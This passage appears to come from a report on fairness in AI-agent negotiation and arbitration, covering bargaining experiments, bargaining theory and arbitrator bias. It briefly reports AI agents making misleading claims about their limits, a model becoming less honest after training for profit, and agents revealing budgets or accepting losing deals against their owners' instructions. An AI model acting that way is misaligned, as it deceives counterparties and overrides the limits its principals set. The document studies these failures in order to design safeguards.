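*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that having a weaker agent was a bigger handicap for sellers than for buyers when agents haggled over real electronics, vehicles and homes. It compared bargains between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, with bargains in which one side had a weaker model. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and weak sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. Homes dominate these averages because they cost so much, but the average discount shows the same pattern. Buyers got 6 per cent off the retail price when both sides were strong, 3 to 5 per cent when the buyer was weak, and 11 to 17 per cent when the seller was weak.

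*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a supply contract in which a buyer who knows how strong demand will be negotiates the quantity and payment with a seller who does not. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini divided the gains.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35% | 65% |
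| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 42% | 58% |

GPT-5.2 took a larger share of the gains than GPT-5-mini did, against either opponent and in either role. Unequal pairs achieved 96.8 per cent of the possible gains and equal pairs 96.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A marketplace that checked only whether deals closed and created value would therefore miss GPT-5.2's advantage.

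GPT-5.2, the stronger model, held out for better offers more often, and Liang and Xu attribute its success to this patience. In the unequal pairs, bargaining lasted 2.46 rounds on average when GPT-5.2 was the seller and 2.03 when GPT-5-mini was. GPT-5.2 earned $931 as a seller and GPT-5-mini $680. Each round reduced the value of a deal by a factor that both agents knew. If the factor is 0.9, a profit of $100 is worth only $90 a round later, so rejecting an offer is worthwhile only if the next one is at least 11 per cent better.

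Longer bargaining and higher profits could go together for other reasons, but a second result also suggests that patience helps. Liang and Xu varied how much each side lost from delay. In the unequal pairs, buyers got about 67 per cent of the gains when they lost little from delay and the seller lost a lot, and about 26 per cent when the reverse was true. Changing the models moved the split by about 17 percentage points at most. Being able to wait can therefore matter more than having a better model, and the phone company has both advantages.

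### When capability does not pay

A more capable model does not always get the better deal. When Liang and Xu paired the flagship models of different companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the gains as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent. Both were highly capable, but Qwen3-Max tended to make passive counter-offers based on its costs, whereas Gemini opened by claiming most of the gains.

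AI agents can also fail to use an information advantage. Game theory predicts that a party that knows the other's limit will get most of the gains. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found the opposite in all five models they tested. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 bargained and only the seller knew both limits, the seller got 28 per cent of the gains and the buyer 69 per cent. The uninformed agents often opened with offers beyond the other side's limit, while the informed agents opened more moderately and conceded more. The informed agents also made misleading claims about their own limits, but gained nothing from them.

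In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, warranty and delivery date. Telling the seller's agent what the buyer cared about most raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the ideal deal. The seller's score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, though that drop could be due to chance. The seller's agent usually understood the buyer's priorities, but it made concessions on them without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

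Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested whether four small OpenAI models used a strong bargaining position. A buyer could pay up to $235,000 for a house, and the seller would accept $225,000. People usually settled near $230,000. Even with a good alternative and plenty of time, o4-mini buyers agreed to pay a median of $235,000, the most they could pay.

A referee should not count on these weaknesses to protect the weaker party, because developers can train them away. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit from bargaining. The model got better deals and became less honest.

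### Disclosing the gap and matching agents

A marketplace could tell both parties when one agent is much stronger. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents identify themselves, and normally the people they act for, to the websites they use. That would not reveal how well an agent bargains, but a marketplace could add the model's name and its results on standard tests. People in Project Deal did not detect the gap themselves, which gives some support for disclosure, but the project did not test whether a warning would have helped. A customer who learns that their agent is weaker could buy a better one, set a firmer limit or look elsewhere, but a customer who can do none of these is no better off. The stronger side would lose little from disclosure except customers who decide not to deal with it.

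The marketplace should not also reveal each side's limit, meaning the worst terms it would accept. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It scored each agreement as 4s(1 − s), where s is the seller's share of the gains, so an equal split scores 1 and a completely one-sided deal scores 0. In bargains of up to six messages between two copies of Grok 4.7, revealing both limits raised the agreement rate from 80 to 100 per cent but cut the average score of the agreements from 0.89 to 0.17. A deal that scores 0.89 gives one side about two-thirds of the gains, and one that scores 0.17 gives it about 96 per cent. Some models, including GPT-6 Sol, did better overall with the limits revealed, so the effect depends on which agents take part.

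Matching agents of similar capability would narrow the gap itself. Pattison and colleagues discuss credentials that could make this possible, but they do not expect an easy solution. They attribute the idea of credentials to Kapoor and colleagues and to Chan and colleagues. In Project Deal, matching would have removed nearly all of the price difference and cost an Opus user about $2.50 on each item they would otherwise have traded with a Haiku user. Total gains in Liang and Xu's tests were about the same for equal and unequal pairs, so most of what the stronger side loses by matching should go to the weaker side.

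But the label on a model is a poor basis for matching, as Qwen3-Max's results show. A marketplace would need to compare how agents perform in the role they will play, as buyer or seller. Matching also requires a choice of partners, which the phone customer does not have. In that dispute, the referee would have to make the company use a weaker agent or give the customer a stronger one. Giving the customer a stronger agent is better for total gains, since the flagship models in Liang and Xu's tests achieved 99 per cent of the possible gains when they bargained with copies of themselves, while the weakest models achieved 91 per cent.

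### A baseline agent for everyone

A marketplace could also guarantee every user a free agent of reasonable quality. Pattison and colleagues attribute the idea of baseline services to Krier. Sharp and colleagues think a "good-enough" tier of agents may handle most everyday tasks, but they expect premium agents to keep an advantage where stakes are highest. They also think widely available consumer agents could compare prices, flag deceptive prices and negotiate.

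*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated how sellers would respond. Language models played six car rental firms and 200 renters. The firms charged a daily rate plus fees, including one for an add-on that renters had to cancel before a deadline. Half the renters had an assistant that could cancel it for them. The assistants saved these renters $13.70 a day if the firms did not react, but $8.70 a day once the firms cut fees and raised their daily rates.

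Renters without an assistant paid about 40 cents a day more on average, an increase that could be due to chance. The firms lost $4.34 in fees per rental before they adapted and then recovered about 55 per cent, so the assistants cost them roughly $2 per rental. The simulated renters read the contract terms on 82 per cent of days, while at most 1 per cent of real shoppers do. The assistants did not haggle, and part of their benefit came from making sure that the renter booked a car at all, so the results support free agents that help with forms and deadlines more than free agents that negotiate.

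A free agent that negotiates should at least never accept a deal its owner has ruled out. Liang and Xu told all their agents to reject contracts that would lose money. In bargains between copies of the same model, at least one side accepted such a contract in 19.2 per cent of cases with the weakest group of models, 0.6 per cent with the middle group and none with the flagships. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36 per cent. A marketplace that chose its free agent only by price could leave some users worse off than if they had not traded.

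### Price checks and cooling-off periods

Software can catch these errors before a deal becomes binding. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for both sides whenever weak models bargain. With this check, the stronger side loses only deals that the weaker agent's owner had told it to refuse.

A second check would compare the price with an outside benchmark, such as the retail price. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers' agents paid more than retail, often after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the agent revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. This check would have caught all of these deals, but it would miss a deal in which the buyer gets a 3 per cent discount when a better agent would have got 6.

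Many goods, such as a broken bike, have no retail price. For these, a marketplace could copy the design of Project Deal and rerun the bargain with the same model on both sides, then flag the real deal if its price is far from the simulated one. But a single model may favour the buyer or the seller. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself in Liang and Xu's tests, the buyer took 91 per cent of the gains. The marketplace should therefore average the simulated prices from several models. A high price sometimes reflects a better product, and flagging it harms the seller less than blocking the sale would.

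A cooling-off period lets people cancel a deal for a short time after their agent makes it. European consumer law already gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. None of these experiments tested such a period for deals made by agents, but even a day's delay could have fixed one obvious mistake in Project Deal, where an agent bought a participant a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Participants who got poor prices probably would not have cancelled, because they considered their deals fair. A cooling-off period would therefore work better with a price warning. The drawback is that the seller cannot count on the sale, or easily offer the item to anyone else, until the period ends.

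Requiring a person to approve each offer in advance could leave both sides worse off. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI systems that negotiated on their own with systems that only advised or coached people. AI-assisted proposals produced larger joint gains than people's own proposals, but people who reviewed the AI's suggestions often changed or ignored good ones. If the person can instead cancel the deal afterwards, the agent's proposals go out unchanged.

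### Replacing haggling with a fixed procedure

If much of the stronger agent's advantage comes from holding out, a procedure that prevents holding out should reduce that advantage. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that markets for AI agents need established trading rules, such as double auctions, because free negotiation between agents appears to be costly. In Erdogan and colleagues' double auction, three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

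When the agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95 per cent of the possible gains. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, that fell to 64 per cent, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less until many good trades failed. An auction should therefore keep exact values and costs secret. The results concern total gains, so they do not show whether a weak agent gets a fairer share in an auction than in a negotiation. An auction would remove any advantage the stronger side has from persuasion and waiting, though that side could still be better at choosing its one price.

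A phone dispute has only one buyer and one seller, so the referee cannot use this auction. It could instead limit the agents to exchanging numbers, which would remove persuasive language. When Liang and Xu did this, agreement fell slightly, from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, and the differences between providers' models mostly remained. These tests paired each model with itself, so they do not show how much the limit would help a weaker agent.

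Liang and Xu also suggest limits on the number of rounds, and final-offer procedures for urgent contracts. These prevent long delays, but can give a large advantage to whoever makes the offer. In Erdogan and colleagues' tests with a single offer and both limits known, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97 per cent of the gains when they made the offer and less than 1 per cent when they responded to it. With up to six messages, their shares were 75 and 33 per cent. Tossing a coin to decide who makes the offer would be fair on average, but would leave almost every customer with a lopsided deal. The referee could avoid this by proposing the credit itself and letting both sides accept or reject it at the same time. Skill at haggling would then matter much less, but the referee would need a principle for choosing the amount.

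## Choosing the starting point for dividing gains

If the referee itself proposes the phone customer's credit, it needs a rule for choosing the amount. Bargaining theory offers several, and all of them give a party more when its disagreement point, the outcome it would get without a deal, is better. The referee therefore has to settle each party's disagreement point before it can apply any of these rules.

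### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash published the best-known rule in 1950. Let u₁ and u₂ measure how much the two parties value a deal, and d₁ and d₂ how much they value having no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Suppose two parties can share 100 euros if they agree. Without a deal, the stronger party gets 60 euros elsewhere and the weaker gets nothing. If the stronger party's share is x, the product of the two parties' gains is (x − 60)(100 − x), which is largest when x is 80. The stronger party gets 60 euros to match what it could get elsewhere, and the two divide the remaining 40 equally, so the split is 80 to 20. If neither party could get anything elsewhere, the split would be 50 to 50.

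When both parties value money alike, the stronger party's share is (100 + d₁ − d₂) / 2, where d₁ is its own disagreement point and d₂ is the other party's. It gains 50 cents for every euro added to d₁ or taken away from d₂. A threat therefore raises a party's share if carrying it out would hurt the other party more than the one making it.

A party also gets a smaller share if it needs the money more. Suppose the weaker party is short of money and values w euros at √w, so that its first 10 euros are worth 3.2 units to it and the next 10 only 1.3. The product becomes (40 − w)√w, which is largest when w is 40/3, so the weaker party's share falls from 20 euros to about 13. It gets less because it would rather give up its last few euros than risk losing the first ones. This may describe how a poor party bargains, but it is a strange goal for a referee.

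### Two other solutions

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal gains, which requires measuring those gains in a common unit. The table shows the weaker party's share of the 100 euros under each rule, using euros as the common unit for the egalitarian solution.

| Stronger party's disagreement point | How the weaker party values money | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
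|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Like the stronger party | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | By its square root | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| 0 | Like the stronger party | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | By its square root | 33 | 38 | 50 |

In these examples, changing the disagreement point moves the weaker party's share by at least 20 euros, and changing the rule moves it by at most 17.

None of the rules has every property a referee might want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) explains that Nash's solution does not depend on the scale used to measure each party's values, but a party can lose under it when its opportunities improve. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids that problem but gives less to a party with limited prospects. If two parties dividing 100 euros start from nothing and value money alike, and a rule stops the weaker one from receiving more than 50 euros, Nash's solution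 still gives each party 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the stronger party 67 and the weaker one 33.

The egalitarian solution depends on the unit used to measure gains. Counting in euros is simple, but it ignores how much more a euro may matter to a poor party. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has defended the egalitarian solution as a principle of justice. *Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) supports his criticism of the arguments for Nash's solution but finds weaknesses in the case for the egalitarian one.

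### The pianist and the trumpeter

*Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955) applies bargaining theory to two neighbours. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other through the wall. The table shows how much each man values the four possible kinds of evening, on a scale from 0 for his worst to 1 for his best.

| Who plays | Luke, the pianist | Matthew, the trumpeter |
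|---|---|---|
| Only Luke | 1 | 0.22 |
| Only Matthew | 0.50 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.17 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0.11 |

Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, and Matthew prefers the reverse. Matthew has what philosophers call a threat advantage, because if they fail to agree and both play every evening, Luke gets his worst outcome and Matthew does not.

Braithwaite's arbitrator reasons as follows:

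1. The two scales need a common unit. Each man has a cautious strategy, which guarantees him the most whatever his neighbour does, and another that best limits what his neighbour can get. Braithwaite assumes that each would benefit equally by switching from the first to the second while his neighbour stays cautious. This makes one unit on Matthew's scale worth 1.2 on Luke's.
2. The arbitrator subtracts Matthew's score from Luke's for each kind of evening. Luke wants this difference to be as large as possible, and Matthew wants it to be as small as possible. Each does best by playing, whatever the other does, so the threats lead to both playing every evening.
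3. Starting from that outcome, the arbitrator raises both scores by equal amounts until no evening goes to waste. Matthew plays on 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke on 17.

From the same starting point, Nash's solution would give Matthew 13 evenings out of every 14, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give him 7 out of every 11, slightly more than Braithwaite did.

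Now suppose the building has a rule that nobody may play without the neighbour's consent. Without a deal, both must stay silent, which is Matthew's worst outcome but not Luke's. If the arbitrator uses the same common unit and gives each neighbour an equal gain over silence, the result is exactly reversed, and Luke gets 26 evenings and Matthew 17. Only the house rule has changed, since their tastes and the method of division are the same. An arbitrator who starts from nightly noise has therefore already taken a position on whether the neighbours are entitled to make it.

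The common unit is also open to question. In his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1958), Patrick Suppes praised Braithwaite for tackling a real moral problem with mathematics, but noted that Braithwaite defended this unit almost entirely with intricate geometry. Suppes doubted that such arguments would persuade the two men to accept the arbitrator's advice.

### Rawls's objection

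The political philosopher John Rawls rejected Braithwaite's result itself. In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he changed the instruments in the example to show why. Suppose Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke plays his violin sonatas. Luke then has nothing to threaten Matthew with, so on Braithwaite's analysis it would be fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes. Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness".

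Rawls thought it was a mistake to start from the parties' actual preferences and positions, though he did not dispute game theory as mathematics or as an account of how selfish people might bargain. He proposed that people should first agree on general principles that will also bind them in future disputes, without knowing what position they will then be in. Someone who might be either the violinist or the drummer would not agree to a rule that lets the drummer play every night.

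Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls also excludes political power, wealth and native endowments as a basis for political justice. That passage is about the principles that govern a society's main institutions. In the 1958 paper, Rawls likewise judges general practices and does not require every transaction to be just in isolation. His objection therefore does not show that one seller with a good alternative must ignore that alternative. But when an AI referee uses the same rule to divide gains in thousands of similar disputes, the rule becomes a general practice, so the objection applies to it more directly.

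### Gauthier's baseline without coercion

David Gauthier kept the idea that morality rests on a bargain but changed the bargain's starting point. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that the disagreement point must be free of coercion. A party may not count advantages it gained by making the other worse off. Gauthier tests for this by comparing the other party's situation with what it would have been if the first party had been absent.

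Gauthier illustrates the reason with a society of masters and slaves. The masters find coercion burdensome, so they offer to end it if the slaves agree to keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain compared with slavery. But once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving, because only the threat of coercion made the deal attractive. A bargain that starts from coercion is therefore unstable as well as unfair.

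The test works well when one side plainly harms the other. It helps less with Luke and Matthew, because each could play every evening in peace if the other were absent, and they cannot both have that. An arbitrator still has to decide what each man is entitled to, perhaps by looking at the lease or local noise rules.

Rawls and Gauthier also disagree about talent. Gauthier lets people bring their natural abilities, and what they have produced by using them, to the bargain. Rawls regards these abilities as accidents that should not shape the basic terms of cooperation.

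### Why a referee cannot ignore every alternative

A party will leave if the referee offers it less than its outside option, the best it could get elsewhere. Suppose the referee ignores the stronger party's 60-euro outside option and proposes 50 each. The stronger party leaves and takes the 60, and the weaker party gets nothing instead of the 20 it would have had under Nash's solution.

This is a reason to give the stronger party at least 60, but not 80, since a split of 61 to 39 would also keep it in the deal. In many economic models where parties take turns making offers, an outside option acts as a minimum in this way. If the stronger party could get only 30 elsewhere, leaving would be worse than an equal split, so its threat to leave would not be credible and the split would stay at 50 to 50. Treating the 30 as the disagreement point would instead produce a split of 65 to 35.

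The starting point depends on whether a party gets the money only by leaving or also while bargaining continues. A firm that must give up the deal to sell elsewhere has an outside option. A phone company that keeps the customer's payment while a dispute is open benefits from delay, which strengthens its position even if it never leaves.

Lu and Stancsics (2024, *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*) found a similar role for credible threats in a laboratory experiment with three players. More bargaining power raised a player's payoff only when the others could credibly threaten to form a smaller group and exclude someone. Even then, payoffs were much less unequal than the theory predicted, which suggests that the players also cared about fairness.

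A referee with binding powers has more freedom, because a company cannot reject an enforceable award. But the company may refuse to use that referee in future, or raise its prices to cover the cost.

### Which outside options to count

The case for counting an alternative is strongest when a party has earned it. If a seller has spent months finding a second buyer who offers 60 euros, ignoring that offer would discourage people from looking for one. The goods are also worth 60 euros elsewhere, so selling them to a first buyer who values them at 100 euros creates only 40 euros of new value. A capable AI agent may find such offers quickly, but they are just as real. The referee can count an offer as long as it has seen it, since an agent could invent one.

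Inherited advantages are harder to judge. A company may be able to wait because it was once a state monopoly, and a person because of a family fortune. On Rawls's view, such advantages should not affect the rule for dividing gains. A referee that agrees can still let the advantage set a minimum share for a party that would really leave, but refuse to give that party half of everything above the minimum. Inherited and earned advantages are often mixed, as when a firm builds a good product with inherited capital.

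An advantage created by harming the other side should not count. Suppose the log in the phone dispute is lost and the two sides bargain over the 900 euros. If they do not settle, they go to a hearing. Each side has an even chance of winning and pays 50 euros to take part. Each side's disagreement point is therefore 400 euros, and Nash's solution gives each 450.

Now suppose the company keeps the line disconnected until the hearing, which costs the customer another 300 euros. The customer's disagreement point falls to 100, and the split becomes 600 for the company and 300 for the customer. The company has gained 150 euros by causing 300 euros of harm. The referee can prevent this by ordering the company to restore the line. If the referee lacks that power, it can calculate the split as if the line were working.

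Gauthier's test helps separate this from an ordinary refusal to deal. If the company did not exist, the customer would have no contract with it to renew, so declining to renew does not leave the customer worse off than they would be without the company, but cutting off a service they have already paid for does.

### Choosing a rule without knowing one's position

Rawls later developed his idea into the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five online studies with 2,508 people. The researchers excluded those who failed comprehension questions, which left 2,101.

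Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of unequal density. The other three were computer players, though in four of the studies participants believed the others were people. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, and the participant chose whether it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players with dense fields, or help the most disadvantaged. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others chose before finding out.

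In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high among people who did not know their position as among those who did. In the next three, they were 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and not knowing one's position no longer had a statistically significant effect. People may not have thought about fairness in the same way when they saw only charts, without words such as "most disadvantaged".

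The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their rule and would now lose from it. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept that rule, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, 29 and 33 per cent respectively kept their rule.

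In the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in the choices people made behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51 per cent. This suggests that people weren't simply insuring themselves against a bad field. However, the 51 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people gave their reasons after choosing and may have been justifying the choice.

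Weidinger and colleagues offered participants only two rules. They note that earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues found support for a mixed rule, which guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. Participants in the Weidinger study were also deciding who should receive extra help from an assistant, and nobody could leave the group or withhold cooperation. The results therefore support giving the weaker party more help, but they do not show that people would ignore a stronger party's outside option in a bargain.

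### A rule that players voted for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, studied a game in which the richer player could withhold cooperation. In each round, one of four players received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. The rich player was chosen at random. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a referee divided it.

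The researchers compared three familiar rules for dividing the fund. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others contribute all of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
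| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule does not reward the rich player's lucky start, but it gives that player a reason to stop contributing. In this example, the rich player ends the round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 by keeping everything. In the experiment, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

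Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, and then trained an AI system to design the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use again. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins each, it won 47 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result not reliably different from a tie.

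The AI's rule also rewarded players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This reduced the advantage of a lucky start without rewarding players who held back.

Human referees did worse than the AI. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In a new group of 244 players, 62 per cent preferred the AI's rule to the human referees' decisions. The human referees had paid too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had.

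Later work extends the method but is not an independent replication. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI planner to maximise players' total return, rather than their votes, in a repeated game where players receive resources and choose how much to give back.

Majority voting could also let the three poorer players exploit the rich one, a risk that the 2022 study acknowledges. In one test, the researchers trained another AI system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and under unequal endowments it paid out mainly to the poorer three. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57 per cent of voters across all endowments preferred the original AI rule. The rich player's ability to stop contributing therefore kept exploitation in check. A company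 bound by an award cannot protect itself by withdrawing, so a referee with binding powers would need some other limit on what a majority could take from it.

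## Who chooses the referee and who can predict it

The same rules can produce different results when different referees apply them. A phone company may have written the contract clause that picks the referee, and its many past disputes help it predict what that referee will decide.

### Why repeat players do better

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) divided the parties to lawsuits into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. His ideal repeat player has little at stake in any one case and enough resources to pursue its long-term interests. Someone the police often arrest for drunkenness also appears in court repeatedly, but lacks the resources to benefit from it.

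Repeat players write the contracts, build up useful records, spread the cost of specialists over many cases, and get to know the court and its staff. Galanter cites an observer of small claims courts who found that a clerk was more receptive to the regular creditors' version of a dispute than to the debtor's.

Repeat players can also shape the rules by lobbying and by choosing which cases to fight. They can settle a case that might set a bad precedent and take a more promising one to judgment, whereas a one-shotter wants the best result in its only case. Galanter reports that the US government appealed to the Supreme Court in only a tenth of the cases where it could have, while its opponents appealed in nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought. Over time, such choices can tilt precedent towards repeat players even if every judge is impartial.

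Galanter offered all this as conjecture. Twenty-five years later, *A Classic at 25* objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing was important in litigation. Studies of arbitration have since tested the idea on thousands of cases.

### Biased arbitrators or selected cases

A firm's high win rate does not prove that the referee favours it. Suppose a firm has 100 disputes with customers, and the customer is right in 50. The firm settles 40 of those 50, and the other 60 go to a referee who never makes a mistake. Customers win only 10 of the 60, or about 17 per cent.

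Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, found a similar figure in real cases. He studied 1,213 awards in employment cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007, counting any damages as a win for the employee. Employees won 31.6 per cent of cases against employers that appeared once in the data and 16.9 per cent against those that appeared more often. When the same employer and arbitrator met more than once, employees won 12.0 per cent of cases, compared with 18.6 per cent of other cases against repeat employers.

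Colvin lists six possible reasons. Large employers may have more resources, know arbitration better, treat staff more fairly, or resolve good claims through internal grievance procedures. These four would help an employer whichever arbitrator heard the case. But arbitrators may favour an employer that could hire them again, and experienced employers may know which arbitrators to pick. Only the last two explain why employees did even worse against repeat pairs.

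In *After the Revolution*, Horton and Chandrasekher (2015) cast doubt on the effect of repeat pairs. They studied 1,407 awards in consumer cases filed with the same association between 2009 and 2013. Consumers won 42 per cent of cases against one-time firms, 31 per cent against repeat firms, and 9 per cent against firms with at least 128 cases. Repeat pairs also seemed to hurt consumers, but this effect disappeared when Horton and Chandrasekher graded firms by experience. The most frequent firms appeared in 23 per cent of awards but 64 per cent of repeat pairs. Colvin had only distinguished repeat employers from one-time ones, so he may have mistaken the advantage of very experienced employers for an effect of the pairing.

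Horton and Chandrasekher think skill is the most likely explanation. They found no clear sign that the most frequent firms settled more often, although the records do not reliably separate settled cases from abandoned ones. Large companies that appeared less often, such as Verizon and Wells Fargo, did no better than one-time firms, which suggests experience matters more than money. But the group of most frequent firms had only six companies, so the 9 per cent may partly reflect those companies' particular disputes.

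### Choosing from a random list

Disputes between investors and American brokerage firms provide better evidence on the choice of arbitrator, because a computer draws the list of candidates at random. From 2007, each side could strike four of ten names and rank the rest. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, estimated how generous each arbitrator was in comparable cases. Among arbitrators on the same list, those with below-average awards were about 50 per cent more likely to be selected than those with above-average awards. Selective settlement cannot explain this, because the candidates being compared were listed for the same case.

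Arbitrators earn fees only if the parties choose them. Firms know which arbitrators are generous to consumers, but most consumers do not, so every arbitrator has a reason to favour firms. In Egan and colleagues' model of this competition, choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise the average award from 53 to 61 per cent of the claim, a gain of about $60,000. About 60 per cent of the firms' advantage comes from striking generous arbitrators, and 40 per cent from the bias of the whole pool. A bias shared by all arbitrators would not appear as a repeat-pair effect, so Horton and Chandrasekher's result does not rule it out.

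### An arbitrator that earns no fees

An AI arbitrator does not depend on its next appointment for income, so it might remove one source of repeat-player bias. This could matter in employment arbitration, where the employer paid all the arbitration fees beyond a small filing fee in 97 per cent of the cases in Colvin's data that ended in an award.

The benefit would probably be small if firms could still influence the choice of arbitrator. In the model of Egan and colleagues, the average award rises by only about 1 percentage point if arbitrators stop caring about future work but the parties can still strike names. It rises by 8 points if the parties' influence is removed altogether. The first increase may be small partly because arbitrators who rule as they see fit differ more from each other, which makes it more useful to know whom to strike. The business that runs an AI arbitration service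 also earns fees, so it may want employers to name it in their contracts.

In *An Exacerbated Power Imbalance*, Stein (2024) argues that letting AI issue awards in forced employment arbitration would worsen the imbalance between employers and workers. American employers' use of mandatory arbitration clauses grew from 2 per cent in 1992 to more than 55 per cent in 2017. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, these clauses can also stop workers from bringing claims together. Stein acknowledges that AI can make the legal system cheaper and easier to use, but warns of new risks.

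The studies of human arbitrators support this concern where the employer chooses the model. An employer could name a favourable model in the employment contract, and a worker who needs the job could hardly refuse. The studies do not show that AI awards would be worse if a neutral body picked the model at random, since random selection would remove both the employer's choice and the arbitrator's motive to earn fees.

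### Models that lean different ways

The choice of model can matter a great deal. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean describe a test on 99 disputes between Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and its customers. Crowdsourced jurors at Kleros, a company where all three writers have roles, had originally decided the disputes. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three, Claude Opus 4.7 in 14 and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in five.

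Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 disagreed on 11 disputes, and in ten of them the newer version sided with the company. If the changes were random, such an uneven split would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. In one dispute, a customer challenged a payment of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence linking the customer to the charge. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled that the customer had not proved the claim. If Lemon could be expected to have authentication records, its failure to produce them should have counted heavily against it.

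The human jurors' results were closer to Opus 4.7's than to ChatGPT 5.5's, but the jurors may have been wrong too, so the test does not show which model was more accurate. Still, a company that knew these results would have a reason to name ChatGPT 5.5 in its contracts.

### Rehearsing before the referee

A company can study a model more closely than it can study a human arbitrator, because it can run the same case through the model many times before filing. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator allows such rehearsals. When the association announced the simulator in March 2026, it said the tool uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human to review.

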